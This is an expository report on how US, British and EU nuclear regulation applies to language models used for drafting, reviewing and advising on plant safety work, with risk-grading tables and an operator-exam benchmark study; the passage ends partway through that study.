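# Assurance and human oversight for language models in nuclear plant safety work

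## The plant work, the people and the models involved

Large language models are neural networks, trained on very large amounts of text, that produce text in answer to a prompt. Nuclear power companies, research laboratories and software firms use or propose them for three kinds of safety work: drafting reports and licence documents, reviewing technical material, and advising control-room operators or taking over part of their role. Assurance is the evidence and argument that such a system is safe enough for a stated job. Human oversight means arrangements that let a competent person check, reject or override the system's output before it affects safety.

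Research on artificial intelligence for reactors goes back several decades, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. Much of the older work aimed to monitor equipment and diagnose faults. Language models process text, and most safety decisions at a nuclear plant involve text at some point.

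### Why a nuclear plant runs on documents

A plant's licence is based on a written description of the plant. Staff must keep the machinery, the procedures and the description consistent with one another, so most jobs start with one document and end with another. For *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications*, Sütfeld and Thore (2025) interviewed nine employees of Swedish and Finnish nuclear companies. One company stored about 650,000 documents and 210,000 digital drawings, and another stored about 4 million documents, some of them hundreds of pages long.

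In an invented but ordinary example, a US plant has two identical pumps, either of which could cool the reactor core in an accident. On a routine round, an operator sees water dripping from the shaft seal of one pump, calls the control room and writes a condition report, the plant's record of a defect, anomaly or error. The report may be three sentences long. US quality rules require the company to correct such defects promptly and, for significant ones, to find the cause and prevent a repeat.

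A senior licensed operator on shift must promptly decide, usually with advice from engineers, whether the pump could still do its job in an accident. If it could not, the crew turns to the technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits and the actions required when the plant does not meet one. Suppose the specifications require both pumps while the reactor runs, and allow 72 hours to restore a failed one. If the repair takes longer, the crew must shut the reactor down. Meanwhile, other staff rank the condition report by importance and plan the work. Mechanics fit an identical seal, operators run the pump to test it, and the senior operator declares it ready for service. Engineers record the cause, and the condition report closes.

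The right limit can be hard to find. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory by Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), puts a plant's technical specifications and associated documents at about 10,000 pages, more than any one person can know. It gives an example from the Joseph M. Farley plant, which applied to raise its power by 1.7%. One subsection of the application refers to a limit in the technical specifications and to a figure of 102% of rated power. Mapes and colleagues found the figure in the standard "bases", a companion document that explains the reasons for each limit, but apparently not in the specifications themselves.

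### The test in 10 CFR 50.59

Replacing a seal with an identical one leaves the plant as its documents describe it. But if the maker has stopped selling that seal and an engineer proposes one in a different material, the company must work out whether it needs permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It must do the same if the plant wants a new procedure in which an operator opens a backup valve by hand. The test for whether permission is needed is in section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59).

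*Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current text of the rule in the eCFR, defines a "change" as an alteration to the plant or its procedures that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will accomplish it. The reference point is the safety analysis report, in which the company describes the plant and shows that it meets safety requirements. The report has roughly 18 chapters, each typically more than 100 pages long. The rule also covers procedures that contain information from the report, including the operator actions and response times that the safety analysis assumes.

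A change that requires new wording in the technical specifications always needs a licence amendment. So does any change that would do one of eight things:

- make an accident already evaluated in the safety analysis report more than minimally more frequent;
- make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
- increase the consequences of such an accident more than minimally;
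- increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally;
- create the possibility of an accident of a type that the report does not evaluate;
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not evaluate;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding;
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes and that supports the plant's design or safety analysis.

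The rule defines the last item separately. Changing part of a method is a departure unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, and switching to another method is a departure unless the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. The rule does not quantify "more than minimal", and engineers often give a written qualitative judgement of whether a change meets that threshold.

If none of the eight applies, the company can fit the new seal without asking the NRC first. It must keep a written evaluation giving its reasons and send the NRC a brief summary of such changes at least every 24 months. NRC inspectors may look at the evaluation sooner. If they don't, only the company's own checks can catch a mistake in it, and the summary may arrive long after the seal is fitted.

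If one of the eight applies, the company writes a licence amendment request and answers any further questions from the NRC. Mapes and colleagues note that these requests often exceed 150 pages, even when the licence itself barely changes. The 2020 power increase at Farley, for example, changed fewer than 20 words of the technical specifications. Much of the interest in language models comes from this writing burden.

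A rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would loosen the test. Companies could answer the first two items with calculated risk figures, such as the change in the yearly frequency of core damage, if the plant keeps its safety margins and layers of protection. They could also change methods of evaluation without prior review, under a checking programme that the NRC had approved. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for Commission review of a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The change to methods would leave more decisions to the companies, so more would depend on documents that no regulator reads beforehand.

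### Who does what

Licensed operators work the reactor's controls. In the United States the NRC examines and licenses them individually, and a senior licence qualifies an operator to direct the others. Each system engineer looks after particular equipment, such as the cooling pumps, follows its condition over the years and writes many of the technical evaluations. Independent reviewers check work they did not do themselves. For design work, US quality rules require the verifier to be someone other than the designer, though both may work for the same company.

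That company is the licensee ("dutyholder" in British usage). It holds the licence and is responsible for the plant's safety, no matter who drafted a document or what software they used. The regulator writes the detailed rules, inspects plants and decides on amendments, but it does not run the plant or choose its office tools. Sütfeld and Thore found that the regulations in Sweden and Finland do not single out particular technologies, and that security teams or councils inside each company decide whether to allow a new one.

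### The safety concepts behind the checks

Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to a release of radioactive material. The second pump is one such layer. The idea covers people as well as hardware, so a second engineer reads the first one's evaluation. Layers that can fail for the same reason give less protection than independent ones.

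Quality assurance is the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that equipment will perform in service. The US requirements are in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which dates from 1970. The NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* explains that Appendix B covers activities that affect safety-related equipment. In the 2026 proposal, the NRC reports commenters' complaints that the appendix's language reflects 1970s technology and does not explicitly address software.

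Language models fit these requirements badly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) argues that Appendix B requires a documented design basis, comprehensive testing and full traceability of a system's logic, but that nobody can readily trace how a language model arrived at a recommendation. The conflict is greatest when the model itself performs a safety function. When a model only drafts a document that an engineer then verifies line by line, the verification can provide the traceability, as long as the engineer actually does it.

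Verification is checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation is checking whether it does the job people need done. A tool that summarises condition reports could pass verification, with every summary under 100 words and in the right format, but fail validation by leaving out the detail that the shift supervisor needed. Nuclear engineers have long applied both tests to computer simulations of reactors, where "credibility" means how far one can trust a simulation to give accurate predictions for its intended use. The intended use matters equally for a language model, because good results in searching manuals are weak evidence that it can rank defects well.

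A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. British nuclear regulation relies on safety cases, while the US system depends more on detailed rules and the safety analysis report.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

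P(t₁, …, tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that the network gives high probability to the tokens that came next in the training text.

This procedure does not compare the answer with the facts, which is the root cause of hallucination, where a model produces fluent statements that neither the sources nor the facts support. A model with no plant documents in its prompt may well complete "the crew must restore the pump within" with "72 hours", because that period is common in US technical specifications. At a plant whose licence allows 24 hours, the sentence would be false, even though it is specific and well written. Hallucination is especially likely with plant-specific facts, because many of them appear rarely or never in public text.

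Engineers have two main ways to adapt a model to nuclear material. Retrieval-augmented generation ("retrieval" from here on) puts relevant passages into the prompt. Mapes and colleagues describe the steps. A separate embedding model converts each page of the specifications, the safety analysis report and earlier applications into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a database stores the vectors. When an engineer types a question, the same embedding model converts the question too. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the question's vector q and each page's vector d,

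cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which comes closer to 1 the more nearly the two vectors point the same way. The pages with the highest scores go to the language model together with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

Retrieval suits plants because staff can add a revised document to the store without retraining anything, and the engineer can see which pages the answer came from. However, it can return the wrong page when documents are similar. The specifications for pump A and pump B, or last year's revision and this year's, have nearly the same wording and so nearly the same vectors. Mapes and colleagues sorted the failures they met into four types: the system retrieved the wrong document, it did not verify that the source text was accurate, the model answered from its training instead of from the retrieved pages, or it hallucinated.

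Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on text from one field. Mapes and colleagues updated all 3.82 billion parameters of a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5 mini, on documents from the NRC's public database. They made about 20 runs, stopping some early, and a run typically took three weeks on the laboratory's high-performance computers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computation because it freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted layer uses W plus a scaled copy of their product BA. Lee used a rank of 8, so B has eight columns and A has eight rows. Freezing W also reduces the risk that new training overwrites what the model learned before.

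A fine-tuned model can learn the vocabulary and form of nuclear documents, but it does not give page references for what it learned, and its parameters still reflect the old text after a licence amendment. Retrieval is easier to check for a number such as the 72-hour limit.

### Why plants want models on site

The best-known commercial models run in their makers' data centres, and users reach them over the internet. All the companies in Sütfeld and Thore's interviews required servers to be on company premises and traffic to stay on the company's internal network. Some required site-specific data to stay at the plant, while others would probably have allowed processing elsewhere within the company. Models available only over the public internet could handle only a small part of the plants' data. The sample is narrow, because the interviews concerned office work at Nordic companies and the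 project excluded safety-critical uses. US practice leaves more room for cloud models, because many licence documents are public. Mapes and colleagues regard cloud models as acceptable for public documents and see a reason to use local ones when the material is not public.

A model fine-tuned on restricted documents may need the same protection as the documents, because a neural network can store parts of its training data in its weights and someone could recover that data. Quality assurance is another reason to prefer a local copy, since it stays the same until the licensee replaces it, whereas an outside provider can change a hosted model after the licensee has finished testing it.

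A plant that runs a language model on its own servers usually has to use a smaller one. Sütfeld and Thore observed that smaller models generally score lower on standard tests, and that many Nordic plant documents are in Swedish or Finnish, for which less training text exists than for English. Mapes and colleagues ran local models of three to four billion parameters beside a cloud model that they list at over 100 billion. A trial with a large hosted model is therefore poor evidence of how well a small local model will work. Licence terms can also prevent a plant from using a model. Meta's terms for its Llama 2 models ruled out use in "nuclear industries or applications", though Sütfeld and Thore call such bans rare.

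### Three uses, and how a wrong sentence becomes a wrong action

**Drafting.** A model writes all or part of a condition report, a 50.59 evaluation or a licence amendment request, and a person edits and signs it. Suppose the draft evaluation for the new pump seal says "the replacement material has the same temperature limit as the original", but no data sheet supports this. The engineer finds the rest of the draft accurate and signs. The reasoning is valid if the sentence is true, so the reviewer signs too. The licensee fits the seal without seeking NRC approval. Months later, hot water softens the seal during an accident, and the pump fails in a way that the safety analysis report does not consider. The sixth item of the test is meant to identify changes that could cause such a failure.

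People had days or weeks to find that error, and two of them were required to look for it. But a false sentence in an approved document lasts, because engineers copy from old evaluations. If the plant adds the evaluation to its document store, a retrieval system can also later give the sentence to a model as a source.

**Technical review.** The model works on what people have written. It ranks condition reports, checks a draft against requirements or looks for similar past events. Suppose it puts the report on the leaking pump in the lowest class with the remark "minor leak, no effect on function". Staff deal with the higher classes first. If the report was the only route to the control room, no senior operator judges whether the pump still works, the 72-hour clock never starts, and the crew runs the reactor for weeks believing it has two working pumps. Such errors are hard to notice because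 nobody is prompted to ask about the pump and there is no suspect document to check. In the invented event, the operator had also telephoned the control room. A plant should keep independent safeguards like that call when it automates the ranking.

A licensee could also use the same model to draft and review an evaluation. A gap in the model's training or an outdated page in the document store could then cause the same mistake in both steps.

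**Advising or replacing operators.** An advisory system informs or recommends while a person decides and acts. During a disturbance it might summarise alarms, find the right procedure or suggest the next step. If it wrongly reports that the pump with the bad seal is available, the operator may start that pump first and lose minutes needed to protect the core. Lee points out that an operator can misread even a correct answer if the phrasing is ambiguous. "Isolate the pump", for example, could be unclear where the pump has valves on both sides. Some of Sütfeld and Thore's interviewees feared complacency, in which people who supervise an automatic system come to rely on it and stop checking. An operator in the middle of an event has far less time to check than an engineer at a desk, which is one reason regulators grade uses of AI by the harm an error could do.

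A virtual operator takes over part of the operator's role, from working through procedures to issuing control actions. Software turns the model's output into a command, so an error in that output can close a valve before anyone has read it. A person may still be watching, but must notice the error and step in while the plant is already responding. The remaining safeguards are automatic: interlocks that block forbidden combinations, the system that shuts the reactor down, and perhaps a monitor, a separate and simpler system that checks the model's output and stops it when it breaks a limit. Errors can also compound in work with many steps, because a mistake in one step becomes input to the next. In a report finished in December 2024, Sütfeld and Thore gave such compounding errors as the main reason the AI agents of that time often failed well before the end of a task.

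## What regulators ask of AI in nuclear plants

The rules that bind nuclear plants in the United States and Britain predate language models. They apply to a tool according to its job and what depends on its output. Regulators have also published papers about AI, but these are advice or research and create no duties. The European Union has a binding law on AI, though it was not written for nuclear plants.

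### Binding rules in the United States

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the quality assurance rule, has 18 criteria. Because it covers work as well as hardware, it applies to an engineer who writes a design evaluation with a model's help, even if the software has no connection to the plant. Several criteria bear directly on language models:

- The licensee may give quality assurance work to others but keeps responsibility for it (Criterion I).
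- The independent check of a design may be a review, an alternative calculation or a test (Criterion III).
- Staff must follow documented instructions that include criteria for judging whether the work is acceptable (Criterion V).
- The licensee must have evidence that purchased products and services meet its requirements (Criterion VII).
- Records must be sufficient to show how staff did the work (Criterion XVII).

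Criterion III refers to "individuals or groups", which makes it hard to argue that a second model can be the verifier. Criterion VII is difficult to apply because companies that make general-purpose models do not usually work under a nuclear quality programme. US rules let a licensee "dedicate" a commercial product for safety-related use. The licensee identifies the characteristics the product needs for its safety function, then verifies them by inspection, test or analysis. For a length of pipe, those might be the alloy and the wall thickness. Engineers can check a program that calculates stresses by comparing its answers with known solutions. A language model accepts any text, so a set of test questions covers only a little of what users might ask, and the model may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

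A licensee can avoid most of this difficulty by relying on the engineer's line-by-line verification instead of on the model, which is then closer to a word processor than to a design program.

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information a licensee gives the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects, regardless of how the licensee produced it.

**Operators.** Under Section 50.54, a licensee may let only licensed operators and supervised trainees manipulate the reactor's controls, meaning equipment that directly affects its reactivity or power. A plant with one reactor in operation needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on site for each shift. Whenever the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. Under 10 CFR Part 55, licence candidates must be medically fit and take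 a written examination and an operating test, and licence holders must keep requalifying.

An advisory system is compatible with these rules because a licensed person still decides and acts. But installing one may require the 50.59 test if it changes the plant's procedures.

Virtual operators are a harder case because US licensing rules for operators provide only for individuals. The rules do allow plants' existing automatic systems to move control rods or shut the reactor down, but licensees treat those systems as equipment and must show that they meet the design rules for equipment. A virtual operator that worked through procedures and chose its own actions would be doing an operator's job. Software can't sit the operator examination or count towards the minimum crew, so a licensee that wanted fewer people in the control room would need an exemption or a change in the rules.

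**Computer security.** Under 10 CFR 73.54, a licensee must give high assurance that it has protected digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyber attack. The rule also covers supporting systems whose compromise would harm those functions. The licensee must identify these systems, defend them in layers and evaluate any change to them before making it. Many plants follow NRC guidance that lets data leave the most protected networks but not enter them.

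That arrangement affects the three uses of language models differently. A drafting tool on the office network may fall outside the rule, though other rules protect sensitive documents. An advisory system could receive plant data through a one-way link and show its advice on a separate screen. A virtual operator has to send commands inward, so the licensee would have to run it inside the protected network and protect it to the same standard as the equipment it controls. A model hosted in an outside company's data centre could hardly meet those conditions.

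**Computers in safety systems.** Regulatory Guide 1.152 is guidance, so a licensee may propose another way to meet the underlying rules. It endorses, with conditions, IEEE 7-4.3.2, an industry standard on programmable devices in safety systems. The standard covers independent verification, software version control, software development tools and separation from less important systems. IEEE 603 is binding because 10 CFR 50.55a incorporates it. Among other things, it requires a safety system to do its job despite any single failure and to remain independent of other systems. A language model that formed part of a safety system would have to meet these demands in full, and no drafting or review tool comes close to doing so.

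In October 2024 the NRC issued its *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*, for which staff examined the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC concluded that the framework is generally sufficient for AI, though clarification or further guidance may help in some areas. This means that the rules can accommodate AI, but it does not imply that anyone has shown how a particular language model would satisfy them.

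### What is changing at the NRC

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The largest proposal to follow was the July 2026 package that would also loosen the 50.59 test. The package is 553 pages long and, by Power Magazine's count, contains 17 measures, on subjects that include quality assurance, siting, emergency preparedness and the length of renewed licences.

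One measure in the package could indirectly change what Appendix B covers. The NRC would define "design basis event", the kind of accident that a plant's safety equipment must handle, so that assessments concentrate on credible and realistic risks. These events determine which equipment needs the strictest treatment. If the list became shorter, less equipment might need that treatment, and a model could draft more of the plant's documents outside the full quality rules. The package does not amend Part 55, which contains the operator licensing rules, or Part 73, which contains the computer security rules, although the NRC has other rulemakings under way.

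The package still appears to be a proposal. The NRC finalised a different rule in October 2026, which lets applicants reuse data from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency calling it the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* gives the same account. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the next final rule, published on 3 November, concerns hearings on licence applications. Neither rule changes what a plant must do before it uses a language model.

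The NRC's new AI strategy was not out by early November 2026 either. At a workshop in September, officials described it as months away, as reported in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. On 4 November the newest plan listed on NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency's web page on the subject, was still the one from September 2025. (The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, after which the NRC began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications.)

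The NRC's 2025 plan mainly concerns the agency's own work. NRC (2025) describes it as a response to federal requirements on how agencies use AI, and the plan places no duties on licensees. The agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, gave the clearest recent indication of what the NRC will ask of licensees at the September workshop. According to FedScoop, she said the agency needs to understand what a licensee's AI does, "what evidence it supports and how it could fail".

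### Advice from three regulators and the IAEA

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Its disclaimer says that readers should not take it as requirements or guidance from any of the three. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others may still make their own assessment.

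The paper sorts uses of AI by two questions: how much the AI does without people, and how serious a failure would be.

| | AI informs or assists people who decide | AI decides, with a person supervising or with little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: people can verify the output before anyone acts on it | Region four: people may not have time to verify the output |
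| **Failure has minimal or no direct effect** | Region one: more flexibility in deployment | Region two: less time for people to correct faults |

Region three includes tools that help with the design or maintenance of safety systems. People have time to check their output, but an undetected error could have serious effects, so the paper calls for a robust verification process. Region four includes algorithms that control or protect the reactor. There the AI has to work properly, or a more robust system has to compensate for its failure.

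An AI application can affect safety even when it looks harmless. In the paper's example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for the turbine, which is not safety equipment, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than it should.

The regulators' advice starts from existing engineering principles. A designer should choose the simplest technology that does the job, which may mean not using AI. Where AI is worthwhile, conventional systems can limit its inputs and outputs. CNSC, ONR and NRC emphasise this surrounding design because, they say, no method exists for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail, and testing alone cannot give significant assurance of a complex system. The lack of a failure probability is a serious obstacle for nuclear engineers, who usually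 calculate a safety function's reliability from the failure rates of its parts.

The paper gives human factors equal attention. Operators learn to trust their instruments because the instruments are predictable and faults are usually easy to spot, but an AI system may give no sign that it is wrong. The paper says developers should settle who monitors the AI, how people will know when to intervene, and how control passes between person and machine. It also calls for training in how the AI fails and for checks after deployment, since new data may differ from the data the developers used.

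The three regulators found no standard specific to an AI adviser in a control room. They would expect the licensee to collect the applicable standards on control rooms, software safety and equipment classification, and then analyse the gaps. Conventional safeguards or further AI techniques might fill a gap. According to the paper, nuclear-specific AI standards are unlikely in the near future, so each early applicant would have to do much of this analysis alone.

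The IAEA's 2025 report on deploying AI, NR-T-1.26, is also advice. It belongs to the agency's Nuclear Energy Series, which is separate from its safety standards. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the report as a broad introduction to current uses, with material on managing an AI system through its life, on data, and on explainability and the human interface. In spring 2026, the IAEA was preparing another document, on the safety and security implications of AI.

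### Goal-setting regulation in Britain

British law mostly states what a dutyholder must achieve and leaves the method open. Every nuclear site licence carries 36 standard conditions. Among other things, these require adequate arrangements for safety cases, for controlling modifications and for ensuring that competent people do safety work. The dutyholder must also reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in practice means taking a safety measure unless the cost, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

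Dutyholders usually begin an ALARP argument from established good practice, but little exists for AI. ONR acknowledges that good practice is still emerging and has yet to be validated by extensive use. A British plant therefore has more freedom than an American one to propose an unusual tool, but must also prove more from first principles. ONR's inspectors judge the argument against the agency's Safety Assessment Principles. For computers in safety systems, they look for "production excellence", meaning high standards at every stage of development, and for independent measures that build confidence in the finished system. Both are difficult to show for a model that another company trained on undisclosed data.

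The 2026 report is about a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and dutyholders discuss a proposed technology before anyone applies to use it. Over seven months, ONR and other regulators worked with four dutyholders on two uses of AI: finding defects in weld radiographs and characterising nuclear waste. Participants built mock assurance cases around the claims that the requirements are adequately defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

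ONR found no fundamental reason why either proposal would be incompatible with existing regulation, and concluded that goal-setting rules can accommodate AI better than prescriptive ones. ONR was assessing its own framework on limited information, and the report is not a formal regulatory position. Independent teams would decide on any real application.

The sandbox offers only indirect evidence about language models. Both uses involved image-analysis systems that do one task, learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. ONR notes that such systems are easier to validate than a generative model with many purposes. An inspector would find it harder to check a 20-page evaluation than to check a radiograph for a crack, because the evaluation has no single right answer to compare it with.

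Some findings apply whatever the technology. A dutyholder that buys AI needs enough expertise to understand how the AI fails, and remains legally accountable even if suppliers take on some of the governance. Contracts should require suppliers to provide test evidence and warn of changes, though suppliers may resist, citing intellectual property. ONR also wants safety cases to consider whether staff will lose skills, especially where a person has to make the final decision or take over when the AI is unavailable.

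### The Adelard risk tables

ONR commissioned two reports from Adelard, a London safety consultancy that is part of NCC Group, both completed in March 2026. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* proposes a research programme and a way to grade risk, designed for control and instrumentation systems, the equipment that measures conditions in the plant and operates it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* defines the terms and analyses the difficulties. ONR has not adopted the reports' proposals as requirements.

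One table grades autonomy:

| | Informative | Advisory | Limited control | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relative risk** | Low | Low | Medium | High |

An informative system supplies information and leaves the interpretation to people. An advisory system suggests actions, and a person must actively accept them. A system with limited control can take small actions without permission, such as changing one setting within a fixed range, but an operator can veto them. A fully autonomous system plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems. Adelard classes document retrieval as informative, but AI used in design and documentation as advisory.

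These ratings are relative. An informative or advisory system gets a low rating only because it cannot act by itself. Adelard warns that such a system could still pose a high risk if it could mislead operators about critical plant operations.

The other table grades the consequence of a failure together with the chance of noticing it:

| | No impact on safety functions (non-safety) | Minor impact (safety-related) | Significant impact (safety-critical) |
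|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures detectable** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Failures undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard uses "undetectable" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. A failure is detectable if conventional monitors easily catch it or if it is obvious to a person. Undetectable failures include those that are plausible but wrong, and those that people could find only through in-depth analysis. Hallucinations in technical prose are often undetectable in this sense, even though an engineer who traced every statement to its source might well find them.

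The table leaves out how often failures occur, because Adelard considers this hard to determine for AI. A tool that is wrong once in ten thousand answers therefore gets the same rating as one that is wrong once in ten. This rating is reasonable for a first sorting of proposals, but a plant choosing between two tools needs the error rates.

Adelard also proposes four stages of deployment, so that the industry can learn from simple systems before it attempts critical ones:

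- **Minimal safety risk.** The AI has no safety function, or its surroundings keep it from affecting one. Examples are maintenance predictions and a chat assistant, based on a language model, that helps operators or designers.
- **Safety-related risk that the wider system can bound.** Conventional limits constrain what the AI can do, and other components catch most of its failures.
- **Safety-related risk that is difficult to bound.** Nobody can fully monitor the AI, but a failure is tolerable, for instance because the plant can move to a safe state.
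- **Constrained systems with an acceptable safety-critical risk.** A failure would seriously affect safety, and the dutyholder must show that using AI nonetheless keeps the risk ALARP.

For an AI system to be placed in the minimal-risk stage, the dutyholder must argue that it cannot interfere with safety functions. Adelard, a consultancy, cautions that unchecked AI output in design work could still have a significant impact. It considers the British industry to be at the start of a programme that could take ten years, and expects the first AI components to be accepted in low-integrity applications within about five. General-purpose AI tools and AI systems in control rooms come in the programme's last phase, three to ten years away. ONR's sandbox report is slightly more positive, noting signs that suitable architecture may allow an adequate demonstration of safety in some applications.

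### Three tools placed in the tables

The leaking pump example shows how the grading works. The placements below are illustrative, not Adelard's own, and two of the three tools are office software, which Adelard did not design the tables to cover.

| Tool | Autonomy | Consequence and detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool that writes the evaluation of a new seal for both pumps | Advisory: low | Significant impact, undetectable: high |
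| Review tool that suggests a rank for each condition report | Advisory: low | Minor impact, undetectable: medium |
| Operator adviser that recommends which pump to start | Advisory: low | Significant impact, undetectable: high |

All three are low on autonomy, because a person must accept what they suggest. They separate only on consequence.

The drafting tool rates high because an unsuitable seal could disable both pumps at once, and a false statement about the seal's temperature limit reads just like a true one. The same software would rate low if it drafted only canteen notices or training invitations. A plant should therefore grade each kind of document rather than the software as a whole. Under the three regulators' paper, the seal evaluation would fall in region three, where the remedy is robust verification before anyone acts.

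The medium rating for the review tool depends on other safeguards. If operators still phone the control room about leaks and a senior operator still sees every report, a wrong rank delays the repair but doesn't hide the defect. Without those safeguards, the impact becomes significant and the rating becomes high. If the tool could file reports without a person's agreement, it would also move to limited control, which counts as medium autonomy.

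If the adviser only reported whether each pump was running, its rating could drop to medium, because the operator could detect a mistake by looking at the panel. A recommendation is harder to check, because the operator would have to repeat the reasoning during a disturbance. Adelard describes this case in its warning about misleading advice, and a plant that consulted only the autonomy table would miss it.

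### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding and has no exemption for civil nuclear plants. It applies to plants in EU countries such as Sweden and Finland, but not to those in Britain or the United States. Most of its requirements concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the supply of electricity. A nuclear power station supplies electricity, so whether an AI system used there is high-risk under this entry depends on what counts as a safety component.

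Article 3 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Recital 55, which helps readers interpret the Act, is narrower. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

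A tool that drafts evaluations is probably not a safety component under either description, because its errors can affect the plant only through several people's decisions. Whether a tool that ranks condition reports is a safety component is arguable. Even if it fell within Annex III, Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The provider would have to document why the exemption applied. The case for a high-risk classification is strongest for an emergency adviser, because bad advice could endanger people. A virtual operator would meet the second alternative in Article 3, although it fits the recital poorly if the plant cannot run without it.

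Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. After a postponement in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

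Article 14 also requires that a person be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An advisory system can meet this requirement by blanking its display, provided the crew can carry on without it. A virtual operator might be halfway through a procedure, with one valve open and the next still closed, so its designers would have to define a safe state for every step.

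## Tests of the models themselves

The simplest way to test a language model is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. This needs no plant or user, so a laboratory can repeat the test on every new model. But the quality rules and software standards for nuclear plants call for verification, which a high score does not automatically provide.

Idaho National Laboratory has proposed a framework for sorting such tests. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) separate verification and validation from benchmarking, which compares a model with other models or with its own earlier versions. One of their examples is MIRACLE, a small language model adapted to search the NRC's public documents. In their classification, verification included checking that the data kept corrective-action records separate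 from design documents, and validation included trying the model on general and nuclear questions.

### A licensing examination for operators

People who wanted to operate a US reactor sat the Generic Fundamentals Examination until the NRC ended the programme in March 2022. Each paper had 50 four-option questions on plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up.

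Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters that accepts images and text, on 14 of these papers. The set included every paper from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021. Seven were for pressurised water reactors, which use pressure to stop the water in the core boiling, and seven were for boiling water reactors. The public copies mark three questions as deleted, which left 697 to score. Fine-tuning and testing ran on one workstation, and the finished model needs no network connection, which would suit plants that keep their data on site.

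The training material came from the NRC's two public question banks, which together hold 4,289 questions. After removing those that also appeared in the test papers, Hwang and colleagues sent each remaining question to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model, with the correct answer and some passages from US Department of Energy handbooks. Gemini wrote a step-by-step explanation ending in that answer. Low-rank adaptation, with a rank of 16, then trained Gemma to reproduce 3,577 of these explanations by minimising

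L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X),

where X is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the explanation. The sum is small when Gemma gives a high probability to each token that Gemini wrote. Gemini had the answer before it wrote the explanation, so it could have reached the right letter by faulty reasoning, and the study acknowledges that a teacher model's biases could pass to the student undetected.

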